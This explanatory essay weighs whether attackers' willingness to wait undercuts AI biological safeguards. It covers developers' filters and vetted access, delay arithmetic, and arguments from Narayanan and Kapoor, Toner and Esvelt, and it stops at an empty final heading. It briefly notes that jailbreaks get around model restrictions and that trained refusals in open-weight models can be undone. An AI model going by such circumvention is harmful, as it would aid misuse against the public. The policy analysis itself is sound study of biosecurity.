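# Does an attacker's willingness to wait weaken the case for biological safeguards on AI now?

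## The question and the terms it turns on

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn a lot of biology from the papers and textbooks in their training data. Students, doctors and drug researchers benefit from that knowledge, but it could also help someone cause a pandemic, so several companies restrict what their most capable models will do in biology. Developers adopted these restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons, according to a 2026 industry report cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*.

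Such a restriction is a safeguard, meaning any measure that keeps an AI model from helping with biological weapons. One objection to safeguards is that a biological attack is a long project, and a determined attacker may be prepared to wait years for a model without restrictions, or to spend those years learning the work by other means. If so, it is not obvious what a safeguard adopted this year achieves. Another objection is that because an attack takes so long, safeguards can be adopted later. Both objections depend on patience, meaning how long a threat actor (a person, group or state programme that might seek to cause mass harm) will keep pursuing an attack before giving up or choosing another method.

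### Three claims about timing

People who raise these objections often run together three claims that need different evidence and lead to different conclusions.

One claim is about the attacker's own abilities: that the attacker would succeed without AI, only later. If this is true, a safeguard can at most delay the attack, and its value depends on what happens in the meantime. The claim needs checking for each kind of attacker. It may well be true of a trained virologist with a laboratory and false of someone who has never worked in one, however long that person keeps trying.

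A different claim is that even an attacker who would never succeed alone can wait until an equally capable model without safeguards becomes available. If so, one company's safeguard stops working against this attacker once that model appears. But that may take a long time, and the timing depends partly on policy, specifically on what other developers release and how well companies guard the models they keep private. A reader who accepts this claim could as easily conclude that safeguards should cover more developers as that they are pointless.

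The remaining claim is that safeguards can wait because the harm is years away. Suppose that no attack could happen before 2031. Safeguards could then wait until 2030 only if they would work as well when adopted then as now, which depends on when the attacker receives help from a model. A developer cannot take back an answer that a model gave in 2026. A safeguard therefore has to be in place before the help would reach the attacker, which in a long project may be well before the harm.

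The objections are hard to reconcile. If attackers will eventually succeed regardless of safeguards, then safeguards would do little whenever they were introduced, but the argument that action can wait assumes they will be useful later.

### Preparation, waiting and defence

These claims depend on three lengths of time: how long an attack takes to prepare, how long an attacker must wait for help, and how long defences take to build. A defence is a measure outside the model that makes an attack harder or less deadly, such as screening of DNA orders, early detection, protective equipment or vaccines.

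A little algebra shows how the first two combine. Let S be the preparation time without AI, A the shorter preparation time with it, and W the wait until an unprotected model is available, all counted from the day the attacker begins. With no safeguards, the attack comes at time A. With safeguards, the attacker can either work alone and finish at S, or wait for the model and finish at W + A. The attack comes at the earlier of the two, so the safeguard delays it by

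min(S, W + A) − A = min(S − A, W).

Safeguards delay an attack by the time AI would have saved or the wait for an unprotected model, whichever is shorter. In a hypothetical case, an attacker would need six years alone or two with a model, and must wait one year for an unprotected one. Safeguards then move the attack from year two to year three. If the attacker could never succeed alone, the delay is the length of the wait. An attacker who gets useful work done during the wait shortens the delay further.

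That one year can matter in two ways. If the attacker gives up before year three, the attack does not happen. If a defence becomes ready between year two and year three, it will be in place for an attack that would otherwise have come too early. A defence that takes ten years to build comes too late for this attacker with or without the extra year.

Nobody has measured these quantities well. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes an attack as a complex project that runs over months. The company concedes that it is hard to tell from a model's good test results how much the model would really help with such a project, partly because little is known about attackers' skills and experts disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Even less is known about attackers' patience.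 In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic lists attackers' persistence among the real-world factors that its trials leave out.

Some defences need new law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contrasting AI's "lightning pace" with policy that "moves very slowly". A short delay leaves little time to finish such defences, but every month helps when a defence takes years.

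### Who might attack, and what each lacks

A lone novice lacks knowledge of the field, laboratory skill, materials, and a colleague who would notice a mistake. Anthropic starts from the fact that individuals and groups with modest resources sometimes attempt mass murder, and worries that a capable model could raise such people to the level of experts. A small group can pool money and divide the work, but it may have no more expertise than the novice, and it has to stay together and keep its project secret for as long as the work lasts.

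An expert-backed team already knows the science and has some of the practical skill. It is more likely to lack people, time and knowledge outside its members' specialties. Anthropic treats such teams as a separate threat because they might attempt weapons that do not yet exist and that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In February 2026 the company judged that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet help well-resourced actors do this. But six months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) said that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could offer significant help to someone developing a weapon.

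At least one AI developer has acted on concerns about users with scientific training. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That wording leaves open what the scientists intended.

A state programme lacks less than any other kind of attacker. It has scientists, laboratories, money and official protection, and it can outlast almost any wait, so a model would mainly offer it speed. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical programmes, and adds that frontier AI could accelerate them. Current safeguards are weakest against state programmes. Anthropic believes its security would make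 it difficult for most attackers to steal its models, but it does not extend this claim to sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers.

The claim that an attacker would succeed despite safeguards is most plausible for state programmes and least plausible for lone novices. For a novice, a safeguard may make an attack impossible, at least until an unprotected model appears.

### Safeguards, uplift and open weights

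The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts safeguards by function. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, or train the finished model to refuse certain requests. It can run automated filters over questions and answers and watch accounts for suspicious patterns. It can also control who gets access, for example by verifying identities or by releasing a model to a small group first. Each option has drawbacks. For example, removing data that might help an attacker also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers, and filters block some legitimate questions.

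The Forum also lists measures outside the model, such as screening DNA orders and vetting laboratory staff, and calls them "societal" safeguards. These are defences rather than model safeguards. The difference matters if an attacker can wait, because a refusal or filter applies only to the model that has it, while screening DNA orders works the same way whichever model the attacker used, or if they used none.

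A safeguard withholds uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with other available resources, such as the internet. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its own services, Anthropic considers the speed, scale and depth of uplift. For questions of timing, the relevant distinction is between uplift that only saves time and uplift that supplies an ability the person would never otherwise have had. In the algebra above, the first shortens S to A, while the second makes an attack possible where S was infinite.

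An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Its developer can neither monitor its use nor recall it. Filters that run on the developer's servers do not come with the download, and users can undo the refusals trained into the weights. Theft of a closed model's weights has much the same result, so protecting them also counts as a safeguard. The attacker's wait, W, depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

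### How developers' safeguards have changed since 2025

Anthropic's record is the clearest example of how a developer decides on timing, because the company has published its reasons for each step. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, AI Safety Level 3, and said it had not determined whether the model needed them. It gave two reasons for acting anyway. Its tests could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop biological weapons, and it wanted to build and refine the protections before the need was certain. The second reason counts directly against waiting, because safeguards take time to get right.

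According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the 2025 measures were meant to make the models harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and to keep outsiders from obtaining the weights. To limit misuse, the company ran classifiers, small AI systems that check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow class of them. It also paid outside researchers to look for ways around the restrictions, called jailbreaks, so that it could fix them. Anthropic aimed these measures at long, connected assistance with a weapons project that went beyond what people could already do without a language model. It did not try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. To protect the weights, it adopted more than 100 security controls, designed mainly to stop sophisticated attackers outside government.

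The biology filters covered less than the announcement suggested. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on conversations between Claude and Anthropic's contractors, a total of 133 million exchanges, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The date a company announces a safeguard is therefore an unreliable guide to when it covers all use of the model.

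Anthropic extended its limits to many more requests in June 2026, when it released Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the new model would pass most biology and chemistry requests to an older, less capable one. The company was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. It had become more concerned about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at real scientific work. Much of that work is dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm.

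This breadth caused problems for ordinary users, who reported that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had expected such complaints and preferred them to holding the whole model back for weeks or months. In August it rewrote the rules behind the classifier and cut the number of biology requests passed to the older model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. Vetted access is meant to fill that gap. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the company has offered one model under two names since September: Fable 5.1 for everyone, and Mythos 5.1, with safeguards designed to allow work in cybersecurity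 and the life sciences, for approved users only.

Other developers have made similar commitments, though with less public detail. All member firms of the Frontier Model Forum have published frameworks that commit them to safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The Forum lists OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", a training method, among the ways to make a model refuse requests for help with a bioweapon. The frameworks do not specify which techniques suit biological risks, so companies with the same commitment may provide quite different protection.

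On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep pace with development, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause has no set end date and lasts until the company has better internal systems for flagging harmful activity, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). Models already on the market remain available, and the pause does not apply to other developers.

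Amodei announced a separate delay on the same day. Anthropic will put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, and argues for slowing down enough to manage the risks. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), set a condition for any slowdown: "we must make wise use of the time we gain."

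## The case that patience removes the urgency

Critics of AI restrictions have two reasons to doubt that biological safeguards are urgent. Some think restrictions fail because attackers can outlast them. Others think a biological attack is so hard to carry out that there is time to wait for better evidence. Some writers give both reasons, although the two rest on opposite assumptions about how much a model helps.

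### Waiting defeats restriction

The argument that attackers can outlast a restriction has four premises:

1. Any fixed level of AI capability becomes cheaper and more widespread, because the methods are public and training costs fall.
2. A safeguard on the best models therefore withholds a capability only until an unprotected model catches up, which takes months.
3. The threat actors who could do the most damage are also the most persistent, so they will still be trying when that happens.
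4. In the meantime, safeguards fall mainly on honest researchers.

If all four are true, honest people pay for a short postponement. Money and political effort would then do more good in defences.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the fullest case that nobody can contain AI capabilities for long. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight Institute, they point out that many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and that states can easily afford to train a leading model. Malicious actors can ignore licensing rules, and monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. They are arguing against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences or a ban on open-weight models. They also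 include removing dual-use capabilities from a model, so their argument covers some of what developers do voluntarily. They think nonproliferation measures, with few exceptions, make society less safe in the long run.

A year later, Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, estimates that publicly available models trail the best ones by "at most a few months, not years". Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should urgently invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In biology this means defences such as better screening of DNA orders. But they also write that evaluating models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They make the point about limiting access when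 discussing cyberattacks, before applying the same analysis to biology.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) goes less far. The essay, which announces a research organisation called STABL, describes advanced AI as a transformative technology and predicts that highly capable models will stay widely available. It favours "a broad portfolio of defenses" that includes alignment but centres on resilience, which it considers the most neglected part today. It grants that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", though it is discussing people who want to limit the adoption of AI, and it objects to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. This is a view about priorities, so a reader could accept all of it and still want biological safeguards on the best models.

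Others who prefer resilience also do not call safeguards pointless. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that misuse could be catastrophic but calls a strict regime "both ineffective and freedom-damaging". Her idea of an adaptation buffer, a period for building defences, gives delay some value. *Preparing for Launch*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), agrees that top-down control is brittle but warns that misuse remains a problem.

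None of these writers argues at length that the worst attackers are the most persistent, although the argument from waiting depends on that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor come close when they write that motivated adversaries can train their own AI tools, while model alignment creates "friction against casual threat actors". A commenter with a degree in molecular biology made the point more plainly in response to 1a3orn's *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay by a pseudonymous critic of proposals to ban open models. The commenter suggested that a would-be attacker could simply train as a scientist, and was not very worried about terrorists who lacked commitment, reasoning that most people who manage attacks of this complexity have a background in science or engineering.

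This premise is the weakest of the four. State programmes are the attackers best able to wait and need a model least, so their persistence is weak evidence about whether safeguards stop anyone else. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* treats the risk as depending on whom the tools help most, and notes that the average mass shooter in the United States has no particular expertise or resources. Such a person may well be a casual attacker in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Friction against casual attackers is a small gain in phishing, where each does limited damage, but it could be a large one in biology if a model would otherwise give such an attacker the means to start a pandemic.

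The claim that capabilities spread is much better founded, but it concerns a fixed level of capability, while safeguards apply to whichever models are best at the time. If unprotected models always trail by six months, attackers always work with tools six months older than those a developer can give to vaccine researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept similar reasoning when they say that evaluations before release could help defenders. Also, their estimate of a few months is for AI capabilities in general. An open-weight model could match the best closed ones at programming and still lag in biology if its developer had left dangerous material out of the training data.

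Narayanan and Kapoor also object to refusals because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. This objection would hold even if no unprotected model existed. A model cannot distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, so its developer must either block useful work or let some attackers through. The same problem arises in biology, but developers there can use more information than a single request provides. They can monitor an account over time and vet people who need advanced help with virology, a far smaller group than people who need help with email.

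### What safeguards cost

Anthropic's record supports the complaint that safeguards hinder honest researchers, since its filters on Fable 5 shut out professional biologists even after the company had loosened them. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* warns that security measures must not hold back research on mRNA vaccines, disease surveillance and synthetic biology.

Some of the people who lose access are building defences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers make models useless for dangerous tasks, defenders lose a tool while determined attackers build their own. Their example is AI that improves the detection of hazardous DNA sequences. Vetted access partly answers this objection, but it probably suits large institutions better than small laboratories with no compliance staff.

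Limiting who can build or distribute models has other drawbacks. The 2025 Knight Institute essay warns that it would reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same few models. A flaw in one model would then affect all the products that rely on it, as happened with the computer worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only employees of a few companies would also have the deep access that safety research requires.

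Narayanan and Kapoor expect such limits to grow because capabilities keep spreading. A government serious about containment would have to restrict open-weight models, then the online services that sell access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They cite two American precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

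The same worry appeared in the 2023 comments on *Propaganda or Science*. One defender of open models expected regulation only to tighten, and would have been much less concerned about rules that loosened once tests showed models were safe. Another commenter thought a ban on open models more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, was quite possible within two years. No such ban had arrived by May 2026, when Narayanan and Kapoor described open-weight models as only months behind the best closed ones. Their precedents are also less gloomy than they first appear, because Congress narrowed the bomb-making bill before passing it, and courts and officials eventually undid the encryption rules.

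These political drawbacks apply mainly to laws against open models. A company that filters its own model does not stop anyone else from releasing another, and it can relax the filter in a few weeks, as Anthropic did. The main drawback of a developer's safeguard is that it blocks or slows some research.

Whether any of these drawbacks is justified depends on how much harm the safeguards would prevent. *Propaganda or Science* compares the benefits of open AI with the anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people, and argues that faster cures for several cancers could outweigh even a hundred such attacks. That is true of anthrax letters, but the safeguards are mainly there to prevent pandemics, whose harm could outweigh those benefits. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, estimates that releasing the weights of models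 that significantly help amateurs would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation.

### The threat is slow

The argument for waiting starts from the obstacles that a model cannot remove:

1. A biological attack takes laboratory skill, materials, testing and organisation as well as knowledge.
2. Most would-be attackers fail for lack of these things, and few fail for lack of information.
3. Better answers from a model therefore add little to the risk over the next few years.
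4. If models start to matter more, evidence of this will appear in time to respond.

On this view, developers and governments can hold off on costly safeguards until the evidence improves.

In 2023 *Propaganda or Science* turned the first three premises into two tests that supporters of a ban on open models had to meet. They had to show that models provide information people cannot easily find elsewhere (the "Principle of Substitution"), and that lacking this information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon (the "Blocker Principle"). If 99.9% of the difficulty comes from other obstacles, a model can remove only the remaining 0.1%. 1a3orn traced every citation on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and concluded that none was good evidence for a ban. The best were statements by Anthropic, which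 had not published the underlying data, and the rest led back to a single experiment without a control group.

Several people on the other side accepted much of this. An employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose research 1a3orn had criticised, agreed that none of the papers showed that existing models increased the risk. The main disagreement was about later models. The policy paper had said in a footnote that it did not consider existing models too risky to release, and one commenter advised opponents of a ban not to rely on the weakness of current models. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models. 1a3orn explained that it was mainly a criticism of the evidence, and that a case against banning future open models would have looked different.

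One of the forecasts that 1a3orn found impossible to check has held up fairly well. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that, without safeguards, there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems would fill in all the missing steps in producing a biological weapon. By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its best model would help novices develop one. That is a weaker claim than the forecast, and Anthropic was again judging its own model. Still, anyone who decided to wait in 2023 because the evidence was weak would have had about two years before Anthropic could no longer rule out the risk.

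Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, reaches a stronger conclusion from theory. Montague argues that a biological agent can do damage on a very large scale only if it spreads widely, is new to the defenders and comes out of an ordinary process of technical development. Because a new organism's behaviour in the world is so hard to predict, Montague concludes that only a deliberate and highly resourced programme could succeed, even if attackers have very advanced AI. Montague therefore favours looking for the large traces such a programme leaves, and dropping "damaging access-control policies" aimed at the many people who work with biotechnology.

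Montague offers the model as a substitute for data that did not exist, and its conclusions depend on how many resources such a programme needs. A team that needs fifty specialists today might need ten if an AI model could do some of their work. Fable 5's ability to outperform experts on some tasks makes such a saving plausible. Even if only well-resourced programmes can succeed, there is still a case for safeguards, because a programme that AI made smaller or faster would give intelligence agencies less to find.

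*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the experiments available at the end of 2024. In a RAND Corporation study with 45 participants, teams planned a hypothetical attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and the plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students and also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but left out much of the method. An earlier study, in which students without scientific training used chatbots, was more alarming, but it had no comparison group that used only the internet.

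Peppin and colleagues add that planning is only an early stage of an attack. By some estimates, about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and the access to materials that the later stages require. Specialised AI tools for biology, trained on data such as protein and DNA sequences, need expert users and are limited by scarce data. Peppin and colleagues conclude that biological harm from AI is "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but call it irresponsible to dismiss the possibility. They recommend studying the whole chain of steps from an idea to an attack before settling on policy.

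Two of its co-authors, Kapoor and Bommasani, have since put more weight on acting early. In the 2026 Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan still stress that an attack depends on materials, equipment and practical skill, but they use this to show where governments should build defences "now". In a November essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues predicted that AI capabilities would continue to improve quickly. Neither essay recommends delaying defences until the evidence is better.

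### How well the argument for waiting holds up

Laboratory skill and materials are serious obstacles, but the calculation with 99.9% and 0.1% treats difficulty as something that adds up, like hours of work. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the chances multiply. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through the stages where a model could help and a 1% chance of getting through all the others. The overall chance is 0.1%. A model that raises the 10% to 50% makes a successful attack five times as likely, even if the other stages stay as hard as before. If the attacker's chance at the stages where a model could help was already 90%, a perfect model could raise the overall risk by only a ninth. A model's effect on risk therefore depends on how often attackers fail for lack of the help it gives, even if that help is a small part of the work.

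The answer probably differs between attackers. Peppin and colleagues cite OpenAI's assessment that its o1 model could help experts with operational planning but could not give non-experts the hands-on skill they lacked. Experiments on tacit knowledge can test whether newer models supply some of that skill. A team that already has the skill may instead lack specialist knowledge, which a language model is best placed to provide.

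The experiments of 2023 and 2024 are also weak evidence about the models of 2026, because they tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which today's models far surpass. Trials with only a few dozen participants can miss a moderate effect, too. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading developers and the risk teams at the British and American government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as "a credible concern".

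The premise that evidence will arrive in time is harder to defend. Peppin and colleagues expect specialised biological tools to improve slowly but also irregularly and unpredictably, so it is risky to count on a warning. Some of the evidence may never become public because, as the SecureBio employee pointed out, people who work on biological risk often hold back findings that could help an attacker. Another participant replied that an organisation that wants new laws based on secret information must be above reproach in its reasoning and funding. That demand is reasonable, but meeting it would not make the information public. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how threat actors use AI.

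Even a clear warning might come too late for filters that take time to build, or for models whose weights are already public. Transformer makes a similar point about specialised biological tools, most of which are open source and have no safeguards.

The time available depends on how fast AI advances. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that this would overturn any current list of things AI cannot do. Kapoor and colleagues are more cautious. They report that when AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. But waiting for evidence works only if the slower forecast is right, while early safeguards would be useful under either.

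### Why the two arguments pull apart

In the earlier formula, a safeguard delays an attack by the time AI would have saved (S − A) or the wait for an unprotected model (W), whichever is shorter. People who think waiting defeats restriction believe W is short, while those who think the threat is slow believe a model saves little time, or that an unskilled attacker would fail even with its help. If either group is right, safeguards achieve little, which can seem to give sceptics two ways to be right.

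A sceptic cannot consistently dismiss safeguards because the wait for an unprotected model is short, then relax about what follows because the threat is slow. An attacker has a reason to wait for such a model only if it would help a great deal. If it would, and the wait is short, attackers will soon have powerful help and defences are extremely urgent. If the model would help very little, its spread is no great danger, and AI adds no new urgency to defences or to anything else.

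In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue both that nobody can stop capable models from spreading and that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about weapons is already online. These claims are in tension, but that doesn't undermine the controls they propose on dangerous materials and equipment, which are worth having whether or not AI helps attackers. The tension matters more for anyone who wants to postpone action altogether.

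In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, one supporter of open models wrote that claiming AI is not useful for making biological weapons is "ultimately a losing argument", because AI is becoming useful for almost everything. The commenter argued that the same is true of paper and electric light, which nobody would ban, and wanted evidence that AI helps with weapons more than it helps with other work. Another participant proposed the better test of whether a model helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

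A sceptic can also avoid the conflict by applying each argument to a different attacker. On this view, novices would fail in the laboratory even with a model's help, and state programmes would succeed without that help or wait until they could get it. The position is consistent, but it leaves out the people in between, such as a trained scientist who lacks one specialty, or a small group with some laboratory experience and nobody to correct its mistakes. A model could supply much of what they are missing. Safeguards would be useless against them only if nearly all of them were willing to wait.

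## The case for acting now against attackers who can wait

A safeguard that an attacker can outlast is still worth having if the world becomes harder to attack during the wait. Supporters of early action mostly agree on this, but they disagree about how long restrictions can hold and whether defences will ever be good enough to replace them.

### Delay as part of a plan

Kevin Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) proposes restrictions that should hold "until reliable methods of containing pandemic viruses are available throughout the world". Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of SecureBio, published the plan about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its restrictions apply to biological research and DNA orders, not to chatbots. The same reasoning covers an AI model that could pass on information those restrictions withhold.

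Esvelt's argument starts with how quickly biological skills spread. By one estimate in Esvelt's paper, other laboratories reproduce a typical advance from a leading one within a year, people with moderate skills manage it after five, and secondary-school students after 12 or 13. An attacker who waits therefore becomes more capable even without AI. In 2022 Esvelt thought that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to find the information needed to start a pandemic on their own. They couldn't yet, because nobody had publicly identified a virus likely to cause a new pandemic. Esvelt wanted to prevent anyone from doing so, since nobody can withdraw such a finding once it is published.

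To delay attackers, Esvelt proposes a treaty, modelled on nuclear test bans, against research that would identify such viruses. Research bodies would also carry liability and insurance for catastrophic outcomes. Esvelt estimates that screening every DNA order could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. Esvelt counts screening as delay because it slows down someone building a weapon but does nothing about an outbreak.

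Detection would rely on sequencing whatever genetic material is in a sample, instead of testing for known diseases, so that a new agent would show up as it spread. For defence, Esvelt wants reliable respirators for all essential workers, supply chains that keep running in a crisis, and overhead germicidal lights, which appear harmless to people and can remove more than 90% of airborne and surface pathogens within seconds. The aim is to keep food, water, power, policing and health care going while the outbreak dies out. Vaccines have a smaller role because a virus can spread faster than anyone can distribute them.

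Delay, detection and protective equipment each work poorly alone. If governments only delay an attack, the world is as vulnerable at the end of the delay as it was at the start. A stockpiled respirator helps a nurse only if someone detects the outbreak before the nurse is infected, and early detection does little for a hospital that has no respirators. Detection systems and respirator stockpiles take years to build, so neither would be ready if an attack came soon.

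The plan also depends on who would release a pandemic. Esvelt sorts possible attackers by whether the threat of retaliation would stop them. It would stop powerful states, which have little use for a weapon they cannot aim, and rogue states, which would want one mainly as a deterrent. It might stop some extremists who want to coerce a government. It would not stop people whose goal is mass death. Esvelt calls them zealots and estimates that there are more than a thousand. Most could not do original research, but a few might have the skill to follow instructions or might set out to acquire it.

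If that is right, the state programmes that can wait longest have the least reason to attack, and the patience of a much weaker group matters most. Esvelt admits that the Soviet biological weapons programme shows states may act against their own interests. Still, the objection that a state could outlast any safeguard is much less persuasive if the state would probably never use the weapon.

Esvelt's precedent for a temporary restriction is the pause that biologists imposed on their own work in the 1970s, when they had just learned to cut and splice genes. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, they concluded that the work was safe if they used carefully chosen laboratory strains. The episode shows that scientists can restrict research and later relax the rules, but they relaxed them because the danger proved smaller than they had feared. Esvelt's restrictions would end only after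 people had built something expensive, so they would become permanent if governments never finished building it.

### The adaptation buffer

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, doubt that AI restrictions could last long enough for a plan like Esvelt's. They cite an estimate that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule covering every model above a certain level of ability would therefore apply to smaller and smaller developers, and perhaps eventually to individuals.

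Bernardi and colleagues proposed that society should also adapt to capabilities that have already spread. Society can make harmful use harder or more costly, prevent initial harm when such use occurs, and limit the damage that follows. Their examples are elections, cyberterrorism and loss of control over AI, but the approach fits biology too. Screening DNA orders makes an attack harder, clean indoor air can keep a release from becoming an outbreak, and treatment saves some of those who fall ill. They meant adaptation to complement restrictions on models, not replace them.

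In April 2025 Toner argued that attempts to contain AI's usefulness for biological misuse indefinitely will fail, because such misuse depends on a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Toner distinguishes this from the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time. Frontier models cost more to train every year, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year once someone has achieved it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

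Many supporters of open models stop there. Toner objects that this does nothing about the original danger, and draws a different conclusion from the same facts. The time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available is an adaptation buffer, during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner disclaims any expertise in biology, but suggests much the same measures there as Esvelt, plus vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. Using the buffer well would take "multiple ambitious, large-scale projects with a real sense of urgency".

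There are two ways to lengthen the time available to prepare defenses. Developers can push back the end by keeping their best models private and releasing open equivalents only after months or years. Toner wanted this practice, which was already normal at the time of writing, to continue. Researchers can also bring the start forward by predicting dangerous capabilities sooner, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps people with weapons-related tasks. A year of extra warning helps someone building a stockpile about as much as a year's delay, and it takes nothing away from the model's users.

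Toner believed that one buffer had already begun. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner took this as a clear enough forecast to justify starting work on defences. OpenAI's report came about twenty months ago, so if a buffer lasts a couple of years, most of this one has passed.

Keeping a model's weights private delays attackers only if the model also has safeguards. If the model will answer any question, an attacker with a paid account does not need the weights. Refusals, filters and vetted access create the gap between a capable model's release and the day attackers can use it.

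An attacker who first obtains an unprotected model when the buffer ends may still need months or years to prepare a biological attack. That preparation time, which sceptics treat as a reason to wait, gives defenders extra time only if they have already started building defences.

Toner does not promise that this will work. If rapid AI progress makes several new kinds of attack possible within a few years, amid economic and political upheaval, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". Even with a single threat, the buffer may be too short or the defences too hard to build. A new technique might also make models that are already public more dangerous, which would end the buffer without warning.

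Events in cybersecurity in 2026 support some of these worries. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. In late June Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, a group of five allied governments, to mean that the agencies no longer thought such abilities could be kept from malicious actors. If so, the head start lasted less than three months. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, the researcher Niels Provos had also reproduced some of Mythos's findings with models already on sale, by running them inside software that coordinated their work.

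Defenders struggled to use even that short time. Aspen Digital notes that by 22 May they had fixed only 75 of the vulnerabilities, and that several maintainers of the affected software had asked Anthropic to report new ones more slowly. AI had made it easy to find flaws, but people still had to check and repair them. An article in Lawfare argues more generally that a buffer gives defenders time but not a strategy for using it, much as a lockdown achieves little without a plan for ending it.

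A buffer ends less abruptly in biology than in cybersecurity, because a biological weapon takes much longer to prepare, whereas attackers can use a software flaw within hours. But a software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, and nobody can distribute respirators that fast. The cybersecurity case is therefore weak evidence about how long a biological buffer will last, but better evidence that defenders need spare capacity before the buffer starts.

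### Keeping the capability from terrorists altogether

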